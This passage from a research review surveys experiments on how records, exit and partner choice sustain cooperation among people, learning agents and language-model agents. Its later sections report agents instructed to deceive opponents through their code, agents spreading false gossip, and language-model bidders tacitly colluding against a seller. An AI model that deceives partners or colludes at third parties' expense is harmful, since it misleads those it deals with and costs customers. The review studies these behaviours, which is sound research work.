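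Honhon and Hyndman found the most cooperation under fixed matching and the least under random matching. Without scores, subjects cooperated about 66% of the time in fixed pairs but 39% when they could leave. In Graser and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, the option to leave never reduced cooperation. The simulated populations had many generations to evolve a trust-building phase, while the subjects had about eight games and no way to agree on one.

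Both scores raised cooperation substantially under random and flexible matching, but only the subjective score did so in fixed pairs. A score could still raise cooperation between fixed partners, who see everything they do to each other, because it followed them into later games with people who knew nothing else about them.

### When leaving a cheat leads to another cheat

Under flexible matching without scores, 44% of pairs broke up after one partner cheated the other, and 60% did after both defected. Almost none broke up after mutual cooperation. By the end of a game, people tended to have partners whose cooperativeness was closer to their own. Theory predicts this assortment, but the effect was small.

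After one partner had cheated, people tended to earn less in the rest of the game if the pair split up than if it stayed together. Honhon and Hyndman measured these earnings as a share of the gain from mutual cooperation, so that 0% means 25 points a round and 100% means 40. People in pairs that stayed together averaged 42.5%, and those in pairs that split up averaged 13%.

In the models, leaving is better than permanent retaliation unless nearly everyone looking for a partner is a defector. But real people can also stay and make up, and seem to have done so fairly often. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of staying, because the pairs that stayed together may have been more promising to begin with.

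With the objective score, the gap disappeared. Pairs that split up got 51% of the gain and pairs that stayed together got 49%. People looking for partners were more cooperative when they had scores, and subjects with good scores were more likely to start well with a new partner. So people lost less by leaving when there were records.

Honhon and Hyndman also tested a version without scores in which both partners had to agree to separate. In theory, this should help because a cheat can't escape retaliation. Cooperation was higher, at 49% compared with 39%, but with only three sessions of each kind the difference was not statistically significant. The rule also trapped victims, since cheats refused about two-thirds of cheated cooperators' requests to leave. After a refusal, subjects cooperated only 14% of the time in the next round, compared with 31% when someone had defected but nobody had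 asked to leave.

### Scores that forgive a bad start

Honhon and Hyndman attribute the scores' different effects to how well each score forgives early defections under a given matching rule. Many people defect at first and learn only later that they do better by cooperating. If their early defections leave them with a bad score, new partners won't cooperate with them, and they never get the chance to learn this.

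For example, somebody who defects for ten rounds and then cooperates for ten has an objective score of 50%, and needs another 30 rounds of cooperation to reach 80%. A partner who gives ratings can instead decide that this person has made up for a bad start. In fixed pairs, it seems that only the ratings helped, because they let partners forgive early defections.

Another way to forgive is to clear everybody's record. Honhon and Hyndman tested this under flexible matching, using an objective score that reset at the start of each game. Subjects cooperated 66% of the time, far more than without a score but substantially less than with a permanent one. In two of the three sessions, cooperation fell over the first few games before it began to rise. Resetting the score helps people who have learned from their mistakes, but it also deprives new partners of useful information.

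In *Play it Again*, Kamei and Putterman (2016) got a more encouraging result from fresh starts. Subjects in groups of ten played four ten-round games, with records cleared between games. Before every round, each subject ranked five possible partners, and the computer formed pairs that suited both sides. Each partner then chose how many of 10 points to put into a joint account. The computer multiplied the total by 1.3 or 1.7 and split it equally.

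Some subjects could see possible partners' average contribution in the current game. Others saw an average based on about half the rounds, or saw no average and had to rely on memory. When the multiplier was 1.7 and information was good, subjects did more to build a reputation for cooperating after each restart. They also learned to stop cooperating sooner as the last round approached, but this didn't cancel out the improvement.

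The effect of the multiplier fits the theory of records. At 1.3, contributing a point costs the giver 0.35 and gives the partner 0.65. At 1.7, it costs 0.15 and gives 0.85. If another round is certain, the condition δqb ≥ c requires a 54% chance of being seen in the first case and 18% in the second. (That condition is for games with no known last round, which these were not.)

### Do people act on what a record shows?

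Records can raise cooperation by deterring cheats or by helping people decide whom to trust. Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma*, separated the two effects by revealing records that players had not expected others to see. The 264 subjects, all students at Ohio State University, played five ten-round games, each against a different opponent. In every round, one player moved first and the other responded. After those five games, the experimenters announced five more, in which players would see some of the earlier histories.

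Second movers saw their opponents' histories in both versions, but first movers saw them in only one.

| | First movers cooperated | Second movers were willing to return cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **First five games, all subjects** | 43% | 57% |
| **Later games, second movers' histories hidden** | 53% | 68% |
| **Later games, second movers' histories visible** | 61% | 73% |

Cooperation rose in both versions, so experience or the restart explains much of the increase. It rose more when histories were visible, but the difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.06 and 0.07 in one-sided tests). Still, the histories seemed to affect people who had been reluctant to trust. Among first movers who had usually opened by defecting, 19 of 26 switched to usually opening by cooperating once they could see histories, compared with 10 of 31 who couldn't see them.

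Cox and colleagues found that cooperative histories increased trust, while bad ones didn't reduce it. This is a problem for theories in which records deter cheating, because they require people to withhold cooperation from someone with a bad record. The eBay buyers who ignored one or two complaints about a new seller behaved similarly. But Cox and colleagues' subjects risked little by ignoring a bad history, because a first mover whose trust was betrayed lost 4 points and could then defect for the rest of the game, which a player who meets each partner only once can't do.

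Experiments disagree on whether people cooperate more when they know that others will see their record. Cox and colleagues cite three experiments with single games in which visible histories raised cooperation significantly, and a fourth, by John Duffy and Jack Ochs (2009), that found no significant increase. Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse, in *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation*, report that information about a partner's past may not raise cooperation by itself. They estimate that some people always defect, whether or not records are visible, and that the others play tit for tat without records but respond to a new partner's past when they can see it.

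### Does exit create cooperation or only remove defectors?

If defectors stop playing, the cooperation rate in the remaining games rises even if nobody behaves better. *Discriminating to Learn to Discriminate* (Hauk, 1997) shows how large this effect can be. In each session, seven students in Barcelona played ten games of ten rounds, each against the other six at once. Two cooperators earned 5 each, and two defectors lost 1 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator lost 6. Some groups had to play every round. In others, a pair played only if both agreed, and otherwise both got 0.

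Subjects cooperated significantly more in the rounds they actually played when they could refuse to play than when they had to. They also became better at excluding defectors as they gained experience. But after the fourth game, a smaller share of all possible pairs had a lasting cooperative relationship in the groups that could refuse than in the groups that had to play.

Hauk also ran a version in which mutual defection paid 1, so that refusing to play was worse than playing and defecting. In theory, self-interested players shouldn't refuse to play in this version, but 18 of 21 subjects did. Seven of them sat out the opening rounds of some games, which worked like a trust-building phase, and then started to cooperate. In one of the three sessions, nearly all the cooperation began this way.

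In *At-Will Relationships*, Wilson and Wu (2016) varied what people earned after leaving a partnership. Their 291 subjects at the University of Pittsburgh played with fixed partners, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Subjects saw only whether each round of a joint project succeeded or failed, not their partner's choice. On average, mutual cooperation paid each partner $1.47 and mutual defection $1.15. In most versions, either partner could leave for good, and both then got a fixed amount in every remaining round.

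The option to leave raised cooperation in the first round from 49% to 63%, but by the fifth round people who could leave cooperated about as rarely as those who couldn't. Paying people more for leaving didn't significantly change how often they cooperated while they were together, but it did make them leave sooner. When leaving paid less than $1 a round, partnerships were still going in at least 94% of rounds two to five. When it paid more than $1, they were still going in 74% to 79%.

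Some people left too readily. Many walked away for $1.05 a round, although staying and defecting would have earned them $1.15 on average. Others gave their partners more of a chance than theory predicts. At an outside option of $1.35, both partners should leave at once, yet 53% of subjects began by cooperating. (Only 16 people played that version.)

Subjects earned more with a poor outside option than with none, because they cooperated more and hardly ever left. Their earnings fell sharply once leaving paid slightly more than $1, then recovered as it paid more. Poor outside options therefore helped mainly as a threat, which fits the theory that exclusion works best when being alone is unattractive.

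### Leaving for fear of being left

Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2015), in *Of the stability of partnerships when individuals have outside options*, criticised an earlier version of Wilson and Wu's comparison. Cooperation usually declines over time, and partnerships that end early have no late rounds to lower their average. This makes exit look better in figures that count only surviving partnerships, but it doesn't affect the difference in the first round.

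Gaudeul and colleagues had 316 subjects in Jena, Germany, work in pairs on a project that was more likely to succeed the more effort they put in. Neither could see the other's effort. In most versions of the experiment, a subject could work alone in any round and return later. Working alone sometimes came with a bonus that raised the chance of success as much as two or four extra units of effort would. The table gives results for each version, calculated partly from the number of decisions that Gaudeul and colleagues report.

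| Working alone | Rounds with both partners on the joint project | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Not allowed | 100% | 7.9 |
| Earns nothing | 98% | 7.9 |
| Allowed without a bonus | 87% | 7.4 |
| Bonus of two units | 63% | 7.1 |
| Bonus of four units | 30% | 7.2 |

Welfare was highest when leaving was impossible or pointless. When exit was easier, the partnerships that survived did no better than those whose members had no choice, so there is no sign that easier exit made up for the lower welfare by ending bad partnerships and keeping good ones. The differences are small, and the statistical tests seem to count each person's rounds as separate observations, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

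Gaudeul and colleagues asked subjects what they expected their partners to do. In the three versions where working alone could succeed, about 89% of those who left believed their partner was working hard enough to make the joint project the better choice. But they overestimated the chance that the partner was about to leave by 20 to 29 percentage points. Many apparently left a good partner because they feared being left alone, a motive that none of the models of cheating and punishment includes.

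Wilson and Wu made that fear more reasonable by changing how much each partner got after a break-up. When the one who left got $1.25 a round and the other got $0.75, most people left at the first opportunity, although both would have earned more by staying and defecting. When the partner left behind got slightly more, people left less often and retaliated instead, but they were then less likely to cooperate again.

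The best arrangement, which gave the larger share to whichever partner had cooperated more, produced very high cooperation and the highest earnings of any version. Leaving a cheat hurt the cheat without hurting the victim too much. This is close to ideal for exclusion, but it depends on inspection because somebody has to know who cooperated.

In *Decision making in the prisoner's dilemma game*, Haesevoets, Bostyn and colleagues (2018) had the same people play games with and without exit, and varied the size and symmetry of the payoffs. Partners' combined earnings were generally lower when exit was available, whereas Orbell and Dawes's subjects had earned more when they could decline to play. Haesevoets and colleagues note that the effect on earnings depends strongly on the payoffs, so a higher cooperation rate doesn't mean that people are better off.

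### Refusing a partner or choosing a better one

The option to refuse may do little unless somebody else can take the defector's place. Kamei and Putterman describe an experiment by Arno Riedl and Aljaž Ule in which people played 60 prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners. Before each game, they saw only what the new partner had done last time. People had to play with their assigned partner in one version and could refuse in another. In a third, the computer put people in groups of three, and each could turn down either or both of the others.

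Cooperation averaged about 10% and declined over time, whether people had to play or could refuse to. In the groups of three, it rose to more than 50%. The record was the same in every version, so the difference came from competition. Only two people in a group of three can play, so a defector risks being left out.

Competition also seems to help only if people have to earn their place in a group. According to Kamei and Putterman, letting people choose their group did not clearly raise cooperation in experiments where free-riders could join cooperative groups without permission. It worked better where members had a say in who joined.

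One such experiment, by Talbot Page, Putterman and Bulent Unel (2005), let people rank one another as future members of their groups of four. Half the subjects in the groups formed by the highest contributors still contributed everything in the last round, when a good reputation could no longer earn them anything. Where people couldn't choose their groups, almost 88% contributed nothing in that round. Partner choice had apparently brought together people who wanted to cooperate for its own sake, and some who were only protecting their reputations.

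### Small stakes and short sessions

Cheating a partner in Honhon and Hyndman's experiment gained a player 10 points, worth about six cents. People may trust and forgive more easily when a mistake costs so little. The evidence on stakes is limited. In an experiment by Kenneth Clark and Martin Sefton (2001), cited by Cox and colleagues, higher stakes made second movers slightly more likely to return cooperation in Britain and less likely to do so in the United States. Increasing the gain from cheating relative to the other payoffs reduced cooperation in both countries.

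Most of the subjects were students playing in small groups. In a session of seven or even sixteen people, somebody who leaves a partner may soon meet the same person again, so leaving in the laboratory is less of an escape than it would be in a city. It is also easier, since nobody has to move house or find another job. Both differences could change how often people leave and how much a defector loses when a partner leaves.

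The sessions also lasted only a few hours at most. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's data, cooperation can change a great deal between a person's first repeated game and their fifteenth, and most of these subjects played fewer than fifteen. Cooperation was still growing after each restart in Kamei and Putterman's most favourable version, but it was falling over time in many of Wilson and Wu's sessions. People who live under a matching rule for years might therefore cooperate much more or much less than these subjects did.

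## Do the mechanisms work among AI agents?

Software agents can play for as long as a researcher likes, whereas students in a laboratory have little time to learn new habits. Some agents start with no habits and learn only from their payoffs. Others are large language models, whose training text probably mentions the prisoner's dilemma many times.

### Learning whom to play with

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, keeps an estimate of each one's payoff, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) gave such agents a purely selfish goal. In every round, each agent saw every other agent's last move and chose one agent to play with. The chosen agent could not refuse. The payoffs were those of the running example with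 1 added to each, so each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

When agents were paired at random, they quickly learned to defect and kept defecting. When they could choose their partners, they at first chose badly and defected on everyone. They then learned to pick agents that had just cooperated, and to exploit them. But this gave cooperators more games, some of them with other cooperators. Agents also started to defect on partners that had just defected, which made exploitation less rewarding. After about 15,000 training episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation and most agents played a kind of tit for tat. They copied a partner's last move even if the partner had made it against another agent, so they relied on records as well as on partner choice.

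In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (2026), Leung, Turrini and colleagues took away most of those records, so each of their 30 agents remembered only the last move that each of the others had made against it. The agents played the same game and again couldn't refuse a partner that chose them. The share of games in which both agents cooperated stayed below 20%. It rose above 40% when agents also learned from games that others had started, but the most common outcome was still one agent cheating a cooperator.

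Leung and colleagues then had one randomly selected bystander watch each game and remember both moves. After about 17,000 episodes, more than 90% of games ended in mutual cooperation, averaged over 20 simulations. A single observer per game provides very little information. Each agent plays two games a round on average, and one of the other 28 agents watches each game, so a given bystander sees a given agent play only about once in 14 rounds. With 50 agents, mutual cooperation fell to about 85%, and adding a second observer brought it back above 90%.

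Observation also made agents more willing to try new partners. They chose 4.26 different partners per episode on average, compared with 1.5 when they had only their own experience. Without observation, agents kept returning to partners they knew and did badly if those partners changed their behaviour.

### Choosing without being able to refuse

The observers matter because being avoided can hurt a defector even if nobody can turn it away. Suppose 29 agents always cooperate, even with a thirtieth that they all know always defects. None of them chooses the defector, so it plays only the one game a round that it chooses itself, and earns 4. The cooperators average 6 because they play about twice as many games.

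If agents have only their own experience to go on, those that a defector hasn't yet cheated have no reason to avoid it. Agents it has cheated can stop choosing it, but it can still choose them, and then they can only defect in return. Leung and colleagues conclude that direct experience alone cannot sustain cooperation. That seems right for agents that can't refuse a partner, but it doesn't show that partner choice always needs shared information. In Graser and colleagues' simulations, agents that knew nothing about new partners still evolved to cooperate, because a cheated agent could end the partnership.

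The results also depend on how the agents learn. Leung and colleagues' agents normally took a random action 1% of the time. At 5%, mutual cooperation stayed below 80%, because more agents learned to cooperate with everybody and defectors could exploit them. At 0.5%, cooperation took about twice as long to start growing. Leung and colleagues had searched for settings that worked well, so an arbitrary group of learning agents might do worse.

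### Can language models read a partner's code?

Language models don't need thousands of episodes to discover tit for tat, and they can read and write programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) began by testing how well 12 models understood programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model read the code of one of 239 programs and had to predict whether that program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated.

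The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was correct about 88% of the time. It still got 84% right after the researchers removed the comments and replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name. Weaker models did much better if they reasoned step by step before answering. Mistral Small, for example, improved from 40% to 80% on the original code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

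Gauthier's condition suggests how useful this accuracy might be. If agents correctly recognise 88% of conditional cooperators and mistake 12% of defectors for cooperators, the ratio of correct recognitions to mistakes is about 7.3. That is enough to make conditional cooperation worthwhile once 8% of the population practises it. Myagkov and Orbell's students, who had only faces to go on, were far less accurate.

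But the programs in the test weren't written to deceive. A deceptive program could cooperate for ten rounds and defect in the eleventh, or hide a defection in code that looks harmless. The test also doesn't distinguish programs that cooperate with everybody from those that would punish a defector, and a reader who can't tell them apart doesn't know whether it could defect without being punished.

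### What kinds of program do they write?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs to play against each other. All the agents ran on the same model, Kimi-K2, but had different instructions. Selfish agents had to maximise their own score, honest agents had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and deceptive agents could mislead opponents through their code. Each agent wrote a program that played ten rounds and could read the opposing program during play. The agents then saw each other's code and results and wrote new programs. A match consisted of ten of these cycles, and each pairing played ten matches.

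The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. In the coin game, players cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour, because a player loses 2 points whenever the other takes one of its coins.

Another language model, GPT-4o, classified what each program was meant to do. Honest agents mostly wrote defences against their opponent's previous program. Deceptive agents attempted exploitation the most and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency, but they didn't score substantially more than their opponents. Selfish and deceptive agents exploited honest ones only moderately.

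Programs read their opponent's code most in the first cycle and much less afterwards. The agents themselves kept responding to each other, and GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of later strategies to be unrelated to the opponent's previous program. So the reading happened mainly between games, when an agent rewrote its program. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs simplified over time into versions of tit for tat, which don't need to read the partner's code.

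This makes the experiment a weak test of code inspection. Tit for tat can do well in a ten-round game even if nobody can see the code, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner don't report a comparison with the code hidden. A single-round game would be more informative, because cooperation there would have to depend on what programs could read.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also estimated which agents would spread if higher earners became more common. In the coin game, selfish agents took over from any starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. They call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. The equilibria are approximate because the comparison covers only three sets of instructions, and somebody could write a program that beats all three.

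The agents in these experiments did not have to prove anything about their partners, although some of the theoretical programs rely on proofs to be safe from exploitation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as "approximate interpreters" of a partner's code. A model can assess almost any program, including those that defeat a formal proof search, but its assessment may be wrong, so an agent that relies on it can be exploited.

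### Four mechanisms in one benchmark

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of sustaining cooperation using the same models and games. It tested six versions of models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen series, each told to maximise its own points. One of the four games was a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperated gave up 1 point and the partner gained 2. The others were a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and a pricing game in which each player gained by slightly undercutting the other.

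With no mechanism, all the recent models defected nearly every time. Only GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues then added one mechanism at a time:

- **Repetition:** the same players met again with probability 0.8 and saw the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players got new partners each round and saw what those partners had done recently. In a fuller version, they also saw how the partners' own earlier partners had behaved.
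- **Mediation:** players could let a mediator choose for them, and knew its rules in advance.
- **Contracts:** players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, averaged over the four games. The last column shows the results after models that earned more had gradually replaced those that earned less.

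| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | Not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own actions | 32% | Not measured |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | Almost 100% |

Without a mechanism, selection eliminated the few agents that cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it mostly eliminated agents that defected or made poor decisions when cooperating would have earned them more. This suggests that competition between agents needn't destroy cooperation if the rules reward it.

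Mediation resembles the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. In the running example, a mediator can cooperate for both players if both hand over their decisions, and defect for a player whose partner doesn't. Handing over the decision is then never worse than defecting, and it earns 2 if the partner does the same. A contract can go further and make cooperating better whatever the partner does. If anyone who defects on a cooperator has to pay them 1.5, exploiting a cooperator earns 1.5 instead of 3, and being exploited earns 0.5 instead of −1.

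Both mechanisms need enforcement. The experiment guaranteed that mediators followed their published rules and that contract payments arrived. Outside a simulation, these guarantees would require something like a smart contract or a court. The agents had to design the mediators and contracts themselves, and each group voted on its members' proposals. One good proposal was often enough, and in the prisoner's dilemma about four in five contract proposals made cooperation the best choice whatever the partner did.

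### Why did reputation do so badly?

In theory, reputation should have worked as well as repetition in these games. The models could see enough of their partners' history, and another round was likely enough, that a defector would lose more than it gained. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation is an equilibrium with either mechanism.

The models punished defectors, defecting on 80% to 100% of partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, so they had little reason to build a good record. Several models also defected in their first round of the public goods and pricing games, which gave them a bad record from the start.

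Adding information about earlier partners didn't help, even though norms like standing depend on it to distinguish justified from unjustified defections. Results were slightly worse with it, but the difference was small compared with the uncertainty. In the prisoner's dilemma with reputation, the models cooperated more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts. They probably weren't using the records in the way the equilibrium requires.

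None of the four mechanisms lets an agent leave a partner for a better one, so the benchmark doesn't test how exit compares with records. *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer, in which eight language-model agents play with their neighbours on a network and can drop links or form new ones. In each rewiring step, an agent gets only one randomly chosen option, either a neighbour it may drop or a stranger it may connect to. An agent that has just been cheated may therefore have to wait to leave, as in the settings where exit is slow.

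### Gossip in place of a score

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, got much better results from reputation by letting the agents describe each other's behaviour in words. Their main game paired agents at random, and no pair met twice. One agent, the donor, could accept a loss to give the other a larger benefit. In the next round, the donor would need help from a different agent.

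After each decision, the recipient could send the whole group a message in one of five tones, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors could read these messages before deciding whether to help. Selfish agents could sustain cooperation this way if they valued the future enough, which is the same condition as for a record that everyone can see.

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models. Without gossip, six never helped anyone, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8% of the time, and GPT-4o Mini helped 36% of the time. With gossip, the rates ranged from 60% to 100%. DeepSeek-V3.1 went from never helping to always helping when it could reason before acting. Results for some other models varied widely between runs, and their averages are rough because each setting had only five runs, with about four donor decisions per agent in each.

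Agents that knew when the game would end had nothing to gain from cooperating. In that case, reasoning models mostly refused to help, even when agents could gossip. Some ordinary chat models kept helping, which would make them easy to exploit.

Agents cooperated much less when they could send only a 1 or a 0 with no agreed meaning than when they could send full messages. Telling them that 1 was good and 0 was bad helped, but several models still cooperated less than they did with full messages. In a full message, an agent can explain why somebody refused to help, which it can't do with a single bit. This result fits the theory of standing, but it is hard to reconcile with Tewolde and colleagues' finding that a fuller history didn't help. The difference may be that gossip already includes a judgement, whereas agents given a history have to work out for themselves who was to blame.

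Zhu and colleagues say that the agents ostracised defectors. In the terms used earlier for people and programs, the agents punished defectors through records rather than excluding them. Defectors were still paired with others at random, but donors didn't help them. A lone agent that always defected and never gossiped got less and less help as reports about it accumulated.

False gossip was a more serious threat. In another test, two defectors praised each other and lied about everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the liars because they compared public messages with their own experience. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), agents choose which listener to tell instead of addressing everyone. That might make it harder for a liar to reach the whole group, but it also slows true warnings.

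### Would they have cooperated anyway?

A high cooperation rate doesn't show that a mechanism works if the same agents would have cooperated without it. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) found in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* that this can easily happen. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and decide over ten rounds how much to put into a shared pool. If the pool ends up below 120, a disaster may wipe out everything they kept. When the chance of disaster is below one half, players do best on average if nobody contributes.

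Four of the five models contributed about an equal share of the target whenever there was any risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, which only lost them money. Several models correctly identified which choice earned more at a given level of risk, but this hardly changed what they did. With scripted partners whose moves never varied, no model consistently chose the response that earned the most.

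The instructions are part of the explanation. In their basic prompt, Huynh and colleagues told players that the group "must" reach its target but didn't tell them what their own goal was. When the researchers added that only the player's own cash payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk. Tewolde and colleagues gave their agents a selfish goal from the start, which may be why the recent models they tested defected so consistently.

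The results vary with the model too. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared small open models with people who played with either a fixed partner or changing partners. People cooperated considerably more with fixed partners. Most of the models either cooperated a great deal regardless of how partners were assigned or cooperated more when partners changed.

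A group of copies of one model can also look more robust than it is. Huynh and colleagues found that in groups of different models, a single agent that stopped contributing in the last round could make an otherwise successful group miss its target. When models that earned more became more common within a single group of six, the model that contributed least did best. In a population of 30 that formed new groups at random, a model that contributed exactly its share did best when the risk was moderate or high.

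For these reasons, the results from Tewolde and colleagues and from Zhu and colleagues, who compared behavior with and without a mechanism, are more informative than cooperation rates alone. They support the claim that some form of record can change what language models do, but they don't establish how large the effect would be with a different model or prompt.

### What would an AI agent's record belong to?

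In these experiments, each agent keeps one identity for the whole game. Outside the laboratory, an owner can copy an agent, rename it or replace the model it runs on. A record is useful only if it stays attached to something that will behave similarly in future or that is worse off when the record is bad.

The simplest choice is to attach the record to an account name, as online marketplaces do with human sellers. But this brings back the problem that agents can easily change names. Suppose that in the running example every partner sees the full record under a name, but a cheat sometimes moves to a new name that others trust. The next partner must still have at least a 42% chance of learning about a defection, so records stop deterring cheats if more than 58% of them can get away with changing names. New names also undermine exclusion in small groups, because a defector that has run out of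 partners can return under a new name and cheat them again.

Copies of an agent cause trouble even if none of them changes its name, because their owner can have them praise one another. Zhu and colleagues' agents coped with two liars but might not cope with a majority.

Attaching the record to the underlying model would stop an owner from escaping a bad history by opening a new account, but agents that behave very differently would then share one record. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's honest and deceptive agents were the same model with different instructions. One owner's deceptive agent would damage the record of everyone else who used that model.

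Updating an agent can also make its record misleading. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, GPT-4o often cooperated without any mechanism, while GPT-5.2, a later model from the same company, hardly ever did. If an owner replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 and kept the account, partners would rely on a record that no longer described the agent. The record could instead be tied to a fingerprint of the exact code and model, which attestation can verify, but then even a harmless correction would leave the agent with no history.

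The most durable holder of a reputation is probably the person or company that runs the agent and receives its earnings. That owner stays the same when the agent is copied, renamed or updated, and has a reason to protect a good record. A community would need an identifier for each agent, a registry that links the identifier to an owner, and a reputation service that collects reports about the agent's behavior. The community could limit each owner to one certified identity, like Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers, without revealing who the owner is. Partners might still want to know which model and instructions an agent uses, since an owner with an excellent record could deploy an unreliable agent by mistake.

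In 2025, Alan Chan and co-workers proposed shared infrastructure for AI agents that would include ways of tracing an agent's actions back to the agent or its user. The experiments described here test whether agents respond to reports once everyone knows whom the reports are about, but they don't test any such tracing system. Linking reports to the right agent or user is a separate problem that better reasoning by the agents won't solve.

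### When cooperation hurts someone else

The prisoner's dilemma includes only the players, but if the players are companies agreeing on prices, their cooperation makes customers worse off. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support this kind of collusion.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) provides an example, although it describes the result as cooperation. In the paper, agents bid for a resource and receive shares in proportion to their bids. Suppose two agents each value the whole resource at 2. If both bid selfishly, each bids 0.5, gets half the resource and has a net gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half but has a net gain of 0.9.

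When the bidders cooperate, their combined gain rises from 1 to 1.8, but the seller's income falls from 1 to 0.2, so the total stays at 2. Cooperation here only moves money from the seller to the bidders, and the study's measure of social welfare leaves out the seller.

The agents reached low bids when the prompt explained the benefit of bidding less, suggested signalling with a low bid and told them to punish anyone who took advantage. When the prompt told them to consider only the current round, they bid selfishly. This shows that agents can collude without talking to each other, but not that they will collude whenever they can.

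Groups of more than two agents came close to the best joint outcome if they could see each other's individual actions, but not if they saw only the total. A cartel, like any other group of cooperators, has to know which member broke the agreement. A market designer could therefore make collusion harder by publishing only totals, but this would also hide the kind of cheating that records are supposed to deter.

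Readable code has the same double use, because it might deter the one seller willing to cut its price from breaking an agreement. Exclusion can also protect a cartel, if its members refuse to deal with anyone who undercuts them. But a regulator may be able to read the code too. A rule that punishes price cuts is easier to find in a short program than in the behaviour of a language model, which may follow such a rule even if nobody wrote it down.
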